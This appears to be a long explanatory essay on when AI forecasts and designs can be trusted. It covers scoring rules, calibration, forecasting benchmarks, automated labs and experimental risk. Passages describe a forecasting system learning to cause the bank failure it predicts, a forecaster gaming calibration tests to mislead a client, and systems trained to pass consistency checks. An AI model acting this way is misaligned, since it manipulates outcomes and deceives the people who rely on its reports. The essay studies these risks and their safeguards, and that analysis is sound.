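Numerical predictions make such tests much stronger. For one failing radio structure, Opus 5.5 predicted that changing two tiles would cut the signal loss from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46. A wrong explanation would seldom come so close. Predicting only whether a change will raise or lower the loss is easier. The model got this right for 21 of 26 edits, compared with about 13 expected from random guessing. Its predicted losses were accurate at 40 gigahertz but about a quarter too low at 80, so engineers have more reason to check its repairs at the higher frequency.

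## When does a record of good predictions justify trusting the next one?

People usually have to act on a forecast before they can check it, as with hurricanes, so they rely on the forecaster's record. AI systems that forecast elections, prices or epidemics also build up records, but a record is good evidence about the next forecast only if people score it properly and the next question resembles the earlier ones.

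### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually state probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain. One dry day doesn't prove such a forecast wrong, so people score many forecasts and average the results. The most common score is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question.

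The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*. The score is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the expected score is:

*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), because it depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the chance of rain is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 90 per cent has an expected score of 0.25.

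Some scores that look reasonable reward forecasters for exaggerating. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, and lower scores were better, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain of rain.

Trading profits are a poor score for a similar reason, because they depend on the timing and size of bets as well as on the quality of the forecasts. On a prediction market, the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens is a rough probability of that event. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites an experiment in which six AI models traded on such markets with real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16 and 31 per cent on one market, Kalshi, while the average loss on another, Polymarket, was about 1 per cent.

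The *logarithmic score* is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. The expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only when *q* equals *p*, where the expected score is highest.

The two scores differ most on unlikely events. Suppose a dam fails after one forecaster gave this a 1 per cent chance and another gave it 0.01 per cent. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The logarithmic score is therefore better for identifying forecasters who dismiss rare dangers, although a single forecast of zero for something that happens gives a score of minus infinity.

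### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster has good *calibration* if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. *Resolution* measures how well the forecaster separates the days that turn out wet from those that turn out dry. The Brier score combines the two:

*Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution*

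The calculation groups the days by forecast. The calibration error is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its share of wet days, averaged over all days. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of wet days and the overall share, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the overall share.

The table shows four forecasters over the same 100 days. It rained on 50 of them, so the uncertainty is 0.25.

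| Forecasts | Wet days in each group | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 50 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% on 50 days, 20% on 50 days | 40 and 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% on those same days | 40 and 10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 60% on 50 days, 40% on 50 days | 30 and 20 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Three of the four forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only one of those three is very useful. The fourth forecaster may know as much as the second but hide it by saying 60 per cent on a mix of days, two-thirds of which have a true chance of 80 per cent and one-third a true chance of 20 per cent.

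In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) analyse an expert who knows the true probabilities, benefits from what the listener does, and must keep passing a calibration test. They prove that in the long run the expert can give any forecasts that are less precise than the true probabilities, as long as each forecast equals the average of the true probabilities on the occasions when it is given.

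A forecaster can mislead people and still pass a calibration test. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever a client buys an asset, and the client buys whenever the analyst puts the chance of a gain at 60 per cent or more. The true chance is 80 per cent on 50 days and 20 per cent on another 50. An honest analyst makes 50 sales, but a dishonest one says 60 per cent on all 50 good days and on 25 of the bad ones. The asset gains on 45 of those 75 days, which is 60 per cent, so the dishonest analyst passes the test and makes 75 sales.

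The Brier score would rise from 0.16 to 0.22, but the client would notice only by comparing the analyst with a better forecaster, because 0.22 might be the best anyone could do.

### How long a record has to be

To compare two forecasters, people should give them the same questions and look at the gap between their scores on each one. Suppose the true average gap in Brier score is 0.01 and the gap on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over *n* independent questions, the average gap has a standard error of 0.1/√*n*. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5 per cent threshold and 0.84 for the power):

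*0.01 = 2.8 × 0.1 ÷ √n, so n = 28² = 784*

Detecting an edge half as large takes four times as many predictions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting an edge of 0.02 over a prediction market takes about 350 predictions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. The second figure is higher than 784 because they expect scores to vary more from question to question.

A gap of 0.01 is worth detecting. In early results from the ForecastBench test, *superforecasters*, people whom earlier tournaments had identified as unusually accurate, scored 0.096 and members of the public about 0.121, a difference of only about 0.025.

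Many questions are not independent. Ten questions about one country's election may all depend on the same surprise. If questions come in groups of ten and the gaps within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions needed rises from 784 to about 2,900.

### How good are AI forecasters now?

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, one question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten bots for the comparison by their scores on other questions, which avoids the winner's curse.

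When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
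| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer result comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is calculated from that value. The bots could be several points better or worse than the professionals. In spring, the scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 shared questions, and the tournament had 99.

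The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be luck. The best individual forecasters are still human, but their lead has shrunk. In summer, four professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Combining more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.

Results on ForecastBench are similar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

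The institute says it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. "Indistinguishable" means only that the test found no difference, which can happen because the test is weak.

*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, raises two more objections. Some of the supposed judgement questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are easy to answer from databases. AI systems may also be copying market prices. In the institute's own earlier analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point about copying is good. If a system copies a market, its good record reflects the market's accuracy and is little evidence of how well the system would predict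 on questions that no market covers.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight AI models 287 questions as if it were July 1, 2026. They let the models search only material published before that date and blocked prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions that Polymarket also covered, the best models matched the market. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the models did worse on average than a forecaster who always says 50 per cent. They sometimes trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, or followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong.

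Testing an AI on questions about the recent past gives results at once, but later information can leak in. An AI reviewer withheld 16 per cent of the roughly 300,000 web pages it checked. When the researchers rechecked 3,087 pages more carefully, they found 14 that disclosed later information but that the reviewer had let through.

AI weather forecasts have a stronger record. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent five days ahead, and predicted their strength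 equally well.

Past accuracy is an unusually good guide in weather forecasting because the same physics governs every storm, the result arrives within days, and a forecast cannot change a hurricane's path. But a season has few storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share errors, so a season provides far fewer independent tests than forecasts.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

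A forecaster who knows nothing can pass some tests. One very simple test compares only the average forecast with the overall share of wet days. A forecaster can pass it by giving a 100 per cent chance of rain if it rained the day before and 0 per cent if it didn't. Each wet day adds one to the total of the outcomes that day and one to the total of the forecasts the next day, so the two totals never differ by more than one.

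This trick fails a calibration test, because it doesn't always rain on the day after a wet day. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test by choosing some forecasts at random, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to a very broad class of tests. He assumed that the test lasts a limited time, looks only at the forecasts and what happened, and is very likely to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, which chooses how to generate the weather:

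1. Suppose nature has to announce its method first. The forecaster can repeat the true probabilities and will pass, say, 95 per cent of the time.
2. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if both players can randomise, the forecaster does essentially as well by moving first as by moving second.
3. There is therefore a random way of forecasting that passes about 95 per cent of the time against anything nature does, and it depends only on the test.

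Sandroni and Shmaya's *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (2013) notes that such theorems prove a strategy exists but do not provide a way to find it. It also examines the assumptions that the tester knows nothing about how the data arise and that the data are finite. Dropping only one of them does not solve the tester's problem, but dropping both can.

For example, suppose the tester knows that the outcomes are tosses of one bent coin with an unknown bias, and requires the expert to state the bias once. Endless tosses would reveal the bias exactly, and a guess would almost never be exactly right.

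*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) gets around the theorem by requiring the expert to hand over a complete theory in advance, including what it would forecast after events that never happen. The true theory passes with certainty, and any random way of choosing a theory fails on some sequences of outcomes. This guarantee is modest, because for any finite list of possible truths, an ignorant expert can still find a way to pass almost certainly, whichever of them is true.

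There are two more practical solutions, one of which is to compare forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a fairly simple test can identify that forecaster in a limited time. This is a good argument for forecasting tournaments.

The other is to demand useful forecasts. A rule that accepts only forecasters with a Brier score below 0.2 would reject an expert on fair coins, who can't do better than 0.25. That is acceptable to someone who wants help with decisions. The theorems cover only tests that pass every true expert, so they don't apply to this rule.

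Willingness to accept a penalty can also help distinguish an expert from a charlatan. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) analyses a contract in which the expert receives a fee, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. This contract can work if expertise means being able to find things out, but no contract works if expertise means already knowing the probabilities, because any terms that suit every expert then also suit every charlatan.

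In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, a treatment's chance of success is either 3/4 or 1/4, and an expert can run a pilot study that points to the right case three-quarters of the time. The forecaster receives a $45 fee and pays a $100 penalty if the prediction is wrong. A charlatan who has no study and thinks the two cases equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time and lose $5 on average. An expert with the study expects to pay it 3/8 of the time and gain $7.50, before paying for the study. Charlatans who are confident without good reason will still accept, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter them all.

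This idea of expertise fits AI forecasters quite well. Wang and colleagues found that a model's gain from searching was only weakly related to its accuracy without searching, but closely related to how many pages it read.

### Where a record stops being a guide

The most obvious way the next prediction can differ from those in the record is in its subject. Forecasters surveyed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* thought AI did well where data were plentiful and struggled with geopolitical questions where data were sparse. An average over many subjects hides such differences, so a record on questions like the next one is more useful.

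Misjudging rare events barely affects a forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster gives a one in a million chance to accidents that actually happen one time in a thousand. On average, this error worsens the Brier score by about one-millionth of a point per question, which is too little to detect in any tournament.

Skill at predicting events about five months ahead, the longest range in the spring FutureEval round, is weak evidence of skill at fifteen years. Testing a system directly on questions about 2040 would take too long, because developers will have replaced it long before those questions resolve.

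Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose depositors trust a system that forecasts whether their bank will fail. If it puts the chance of failure below 50 per cent, they leave their money in and the bank fails 10 per cent of the time. If it puts the chance above 50 per cent, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 98 per cent of the time. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 98 per cent are both accurate, but their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.02, and lower is better. A system trained to get good scores would therefore learn to forecast 98 per cent, which makes the bank far more likely to fail.

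Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke propose a remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random device sometimes hides the system's answer from everyone, and developers reward the system only for its accuracy on those occasions. The system then gains no reward by influencing events through its answers, and in the bank example it would predict 10 per cent. But its answers predict what will happen if nobody reads them. Its forecast of flood deaths, for example, would be the number expected without a warning. That is useful to know, but the actual number may be lower if people read the forecast and act on it.

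The last gap concerns "what if" forecasts, such as how many people would die in a storm if the city evacuated. People can score such a forecast only when someone takes the action it describes, and those cases may be unusual. Cities evacuate before the worst storms, so a system that learns from the record might wrongly predict that evacuating increases deaths. The neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths had the same flaw, since it was accurate only under the care that hospitals already gave.

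Forecasts of what would happen under different actions may be the ones people need most. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that the probability of a single outcome is of little help to decision-makers, who need to know why it is likely and what would change it. He hopes that AI can cheaply analyse many alternatives. But a good record on tournament questions is only weak evidence that such analyses are right. The best evidence would come from choosing some actions at random, as in the Swiss trial of refugee placement, but doing so is often impractical or unethical.

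### Checking forecasts that nobody can score yet

People can test some forecasts before the outcome is known by checking whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and a system gives each a 60 per cent chance. Whoever wins, the system's two Brier scores will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Two forecasts of 50 per cent would add up to 0.50, so the original pair is certain to score worse.

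Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this into an automatic test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The test generates related questions and calculates how much a trader could win for certain by betting against the system at its own odds. In the election example, the trader sells the system a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, pays one dollar on the winning ticket, and keeps 20 cents. Other checks use the fact that an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2040, or that two events together can't be more likely than either alone.

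The researchers found that systems with more consistent forecasts also tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, so consistency is a useful early sign of accuracy on questions about distant events. But it is much better at exposing bad forecasts than at confirming good ones. A system that gives every yes-or-no question and its opposite a 50 per cent chance passes the election check, even though its forecasts contain no information about the outcomes. The link with accuracy could also weaken if developers trained a system to pass such checks.

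### An AI that only predicts and explains

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building a powerful "Scientist AI" designed only to make predictions and explain them. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world, but it could help researchers and act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

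An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024), explains how such a guardrail could be cautious. Suppose the system gives three theories probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0 per cent under the first, 0.1 per cent under the second and 20 per cent under the third. The average risk is about 2 per cent. A cautious guardrail would instead use the highest risk given by any reasonably plausible theory, which here is 20 per cent. It would block many harmless actions, and would protect people only if one of the theories it considered was close to the truth.

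The proposal has an advantage over an agent because people can score a predictor's ordinary forecasts and find out where it is weak. The guardrail's forecasts are much harder to score. They are about what would happen if an action were taken, they often concern rare harms, and when the guardrail blocks the action, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Bengio and colleagues want trust to come mainly from training, which is meant to make the system's probabilities approach those that follow from the evidence. Whether a particular neural network has got close is an empirical question, and people can check it directly only on questions whose answers become known.

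A system without goals can still influence events. For example, its forecast could cause a bank to fail. If an operator repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and then takes that action, the operator and the predictor together behave much like the agent the proposal was meant to avoid.

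## What do the cost, delay and danger of experiments change?

A computer can usually check a formal proof within hours and without risk to anyone, while a drug trial takes years and exposes people to the drug. Such delays and risks limit how many AI-generated hypotheses, predictions and designs people can test, and some are dangerous to test at all.

### What a check costs

The table gives rough figures for five kinds of check. A binding test costs about $200, a typical commercial price rather than a published average. The cancer biology project spent about $2 million repeating 50 experiments. The Phase 3 figures are in 2013 dollars and come from a 2016 survey of drug companies by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen. The last row is the Women's Health Initiative's trial of hormone pills, which followed 16,608 healthy women.

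| Check | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running a proof checker | almost nothing | seconds to hours |
| Binding test of one protein design | about $200 | a few weeks |
| Replication of one cancer experiment | about $40,000 | nearly 4 years |
| Phase 3 trials of one drug | $255 million | nearly 4 years |
| Long trial in healthy people | $260 million | about 5 years |

Some of this time is avoidable. The cancer project took so long partly because the original papers did not give enough detail to repeat any of the 193 experiments in its initial plan, so the team had to ask the authors. A robotic laboratory needs complete written instructions anyway, and an AI system can include them with its result.

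Delay also costs money. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* (Mahlich, Bartol and Dheban, 2021) uses DiMasi's estimate that each approved drug costs $2.56 billion to develop, including the cost of drugs that fail. The estimate adds 10.5 per cent a year for tying up investors' money, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. Actual spending was about $1.4 billion, so waiting accounts for nearly half of the total. The data were confidential and came from ten companies, and a 2020 study of public accounts put the median cost at about $1 billion.

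### More candidates than tests

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments. Among those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output.

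The scientists surveyed came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the survey did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, so a longer backlog may contain few extra ideas worth testing.

AI can generate far more protein designs than a laboratory can afford to test. According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), Claude produced 318,000 designs in 64 hours. A laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 bound well enough to meet the target. Testing all 318,000 at $200 each would have cost about $64 million.

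If a laboratory receives 500 candidates a week and can test 50, its queue will hold 23,400 after a year. Testing them in order, the laboratory would take nine years to reach the newest one. In practice, people drop most candidates based on a computer score, test each one less thoroughly, or measure something that takes less time than the outcome they care about.

Testing candidates less thoroughly is tempting because it produces more apparent successes. Suppose a laboratory can make 1,000 measurements and 10 per cent of its candidates are good. Each measurement passes 90 per cent of good candidates and 5 per cent of bad ones, and errors in repeated measurements are independent.

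| Plan | Good candidates accepted | Bad candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1,000 candidates once | 90 | 45 |
| Test 881 once, then retest the 119 that pass | 71 | 2 |

The laboratory that skips the second test reports 135 successes instead of 73. A third of the 135 are false, which other people discover later, when they rely on the results.

Quicker measures are common in medicine, where researchers call them *surrogate endpoints*. Mahlich and colleagues explain why companies want them. Alzheimer's disease starts damaging the brain many years before symptoms appear, so a trial of early treatment would take long enough to use up much of the drug's patent term.

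In June 2021, the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Only one of two large trials had suggested that it slowed mental decline. The FDA required another trial to confirm the benefit, but Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 before finishing that trial. Plaque clearance had some value as a measure, since a similar drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, but plaque clearance alone could not show whether aducanumab helped patients.

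If AI speeds up only part of a research project, the remaining part limits how much faster the whole project can go. If experiments take 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, times as fast. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), estimates a gain of about two times in computational fields with current technology and up to 16 times in the future, with laboratory work holding back biology and chemistry. For a single project to go 16 times as fast, the part that AI does not speed up could take no more than about 6 per cent of the original time.

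### What automated laboratories have achieved

In a *self-driving laboratory*, robots run experiments and an algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones. In one large project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for the mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients that makes proteins without living cells.

Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the lab tested 29,527 recipes in six months. The best recipe made a test protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the total as more than 36,000 recipes.

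Each test used 20 microlitres of liquid. At the earlier recipe's price, the ingredients for each cost about three cents, so most of the money in such experiments goes on the robots and the people who look after them.

GPT-5 deserves credit for only part of the saving. The largest improvement came after people had switched to a different DNA template, prepared the cell extract better, and given the model internet access and the paper describing the previous record. People also mixed the reagents and loaded the machines. The $698 came from another laboratory's published figures, and the team tested only one protein. Still, Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the earlier record, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

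The experiment also shows how a cheap, fast test can mislead. The robots mostly used plates with 384 tiny wells, but the same recipes produced roughly four to ten times as much protein in larger tubes, probably because more oxygen reached them. Of the six best recipes, the one that made protein most cheaply in tubes had the lowest yield in the plates. The recipe with the highest yield in the plates cost $466 a gram in tubes, about 10 per cent more than the cheapest. Smith and colleagues avoided choosing by plate yield alone by retesting a varied group of recipes in tubes.

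Other laboratories have also become much faster. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one that tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and a shared facility at Carnegie Mellon University with more than 80 major instruments. Connecting instruments has been slow work for specialists. *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a common way for AI agents to control laboratory instruments, which Anthropic says cuts set-up time from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

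A faster laboratory can also make mistakes faster. The A-Lab at Berkeley now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). *Nature* has corrected the laboratory's 2023 paper, which reported dozens of new compounds. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the corrected paper shows the laboratory made its target compounds, by revised criteria, but does not settle whether the laboratory discovered 43 new materials.

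### Waiting that robots cannot shorten

Robots help most when the slow part of an experiment is human handling, and much less when it is the process under study. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) describes a system that set up an experiment on tiny light-emitting crystals, with 96 small reactions and 19 robotic steps. The reactions then spent eight hours at 60°C. More robots could run more plates at once, but each plate would still need eight hours.

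Experiments on animals are harder to automate, and James Zou of Stanford told Hall that robots can mostly do only some kinds of chemistry. Trials in people depend on finding volunteers. Roland reports that drug development in 2025 was as slow as at any time in the past decade, partly because trials enrolled patients slowly and companies left longer gaps between trials.

Money can shorten some trials by paying for more participants. If a trial ends when enough people have fallen ill, enrolling twice as many people roughly halves the wait. Pfizer and BioNTech began a large trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in July 2020, enrolled about 43,000 people, and had counted 170 cases of the disease by mid-November. This was possible because infection was common and the vaccine acted within weeks. Enrolling more people doesn't shorten the wait to learn what a drug does after five years.

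Crops pose a similar problem. In most places a farmer gets one maize harvest a year. Plant breeders can grow up to six generations of wheat a year in a greenhouse by keeping the lights on for 22 hours a day, which helps them produce new varieties. But a greenhouse has no droughts, storms or local pests, so breeders still need several seasons to see how the wheat does in fields.

### Simulated trials

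Some companies hope to predict a trial's result before anyone runs it. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, uses DNA sequencing data to simulate patients who match a trial's entry criteria, then models how the drug affects them. In July 2026, it gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials, and five of the first six were right, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story from October. One correct prediction was that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would bring little benefit. Novartis's shares fell 11 per cent when the drug failed, so investors had not expected the failure.

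The right way to validate a simulator is to have it make predictions before the results exist, because it cannot have learned from them. But tossing a coin would get at least five of six predictions right 11 per cent of the time. Showing that a simulator is right 80 per cent of the time, rather than 60, would take about 40 trials. Someone other than the company should choose the trials, since some are easy to predict, and the simulator's predictions should be compared with those of analysts and the stock market.

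Regulators have accepted simulation when researchers could check the model closely against data from real patients. In 2008, the FDA agreed that a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, could replace animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. Blood sugar responds to insulin within hours and doctors can measure it every few minutes, so the developers had plenty of data for this. The software still had to go through trials in people.

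Even an imperfect simulator could save a lot of money. Suppose 55 of 100 drugs would pass Phase 3, as in Norstella's figures, and the simulator correctly identifies 80 per cent of the drugs that would pass and 80 per cent of those that would fail. A company that relies on its predictions drops 47 drugs and saves about $12 billion, at $255 million each. Of the 53 it tests, 44 pass, so the pass rate rises from 55 to 83 per cent. But 11 of the dropped drugs would have passed, and the company never learns which. It could estimate how often the simulator wrongly rejects a drug by running trials of a few rejected drugs, chosen at random.

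### Many small tests or a few large ones

People with a fixed testing budget can test a few candidates thoroughly or many candidates roughly. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied this choice for online experiments, in which a company shows a change to some users and compares them with the rest. They found that the better choice depends on how rare and how large the big successes are. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, the best 2 per cent of ideas produced about three-quarters of the gains.

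Suppose a laboratory can make 160 measurements, and the error in each has a standard deviation of 2 points. It adopts an idea only if its expected value after testing is positive, and adopting a bad idea loses 1 point. The table compares a field where one idea in ten is worth 1 point with a field where one in a hundred is worth 10 points.

| Ideas tested | Measurements of each | Total gain, 1 in 10 worth 1 point | Total gain, 1 in 100 worth 10 points |
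|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 160 | 1 | 0.2 | 15.7 |

If the successes are small, the laboratory can't distinguish them from error with a single measurement, so it adopts almost nothing. If a success is worth 10 points, one measurement is usually enough to detect it, so the laboratory does best by trying as many ideas as possible.

In Azevedo and colleagues' model, the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*ᵃ when *x* is large. Even a tiny test of an untried idea is very valuable if *a* is below 3, because huge successes are then common enough, but almost worthless if *a* is above 3.

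Many small tests work better when candidates take little effort to make and a few are likely to be outstanding, as in a search for new catalysts. Fewer, larger tests work better when every candidate is expensive to make or a false success would lead to a $255 million trial. Small tests are also a poor guide to safety because they easily miss rare harms.

Researchers can also save money by testing several treatments against one control group. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial described by Mahlich and colleagues, did this and could stop testing treatments that were not working. Five separate trials with 500 patients in each group would need 5,000 patients, but one trial of the same five treatments with a shared control group would need 3,000. Mahlich and colleagues, who worked for the drug company Janssen when they wrote the paper, calculate that more flexible trials could cut the cost of a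 new drug by 14 per cent. That figure assumes that such trials would raise the Phase 3 pass rate from 62 to 80 per cent, which the paper does not show.

### When the test does the harm

Unlike checking a proof about a molecule, testing the molecule requires someone to make it, and a trial in people puts the participants at risk.

On March 13, 2006, doctors at a trial unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, and the doctors dosed the men about ten minutes apart.

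Within 90 minutes, all six men had a violent immune reaction, and by the next day they were critically ill with failing organs. They all survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Researchers later found that the antibody activates certain human immune cells by binding to a molecule that the same cells in monkeys lack. The monkeys would have stayed well whether or not the drug caused this reaction in people, so their good health was almost no evidence that it wouldn't.

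An expert group set up by the British government recommended changes that year, and the European Medicines Agency issued new guidance in 2007. For high-risk drugs, researchers should now base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have an effect in people, not just on the largest amount that seems harmless in animals. They should also give that dose to one person and wait before treating the next. If the London doctors had waited a few hours, probably only one man would have fallen ill. A Russian company later restarted trials at a thousandth of the London dose and raised the dose in small steps without causing the reaction.

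Caution about the first dose did not prevent harm in a French trial of a different drug, BIA 10-2474, in January 2016. Lower doses had seemed safe. After one volunteer went to hospital, the clinic gave the others in his group another dose the next morning. The first volunteer died, and five more went to hospital. The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance in 2017 to put more emphasis on deciding in advance what would make researchers stop.

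*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command in an automated laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people. Software checks can stop some of these commands. In the GPT-5 project, a program rejected any design that the robots could not physically carry out, though passing this check did not show that a design was safe. Bai and colleagues' system practises new operations in simulation, and people approve its plans before the robots act.

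### Releases that cannot be undone

Unlike a drug, which doctors can stop giving, a living thing that has spread can't be recalled. In 1995, Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia, to see whether it could control the country's wild rabbits. The virus escaped, probably carried by insects, and reached the mainland by October. It then spread across much of the country before the government had decided whether to release it.

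Gene drives raise the same problem. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so a few released animals could in principle spread it through a whole wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, so delay is dangerous too. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that gene drives were not ready for release and recommended testing them in stages, starting in the laboratory.

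Starting with a small release does not limit the harm from a gene drive, because the number of animals released does not determine how far the genetic change spreads. Scientists can design drives that die out after a few generations and test them in cages first. But whether a drive dies out in the wild depends on conditions missing from cages, such as weather, migration and breeding with neighbouring populations.

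## What if the artifact was made to pass the test?

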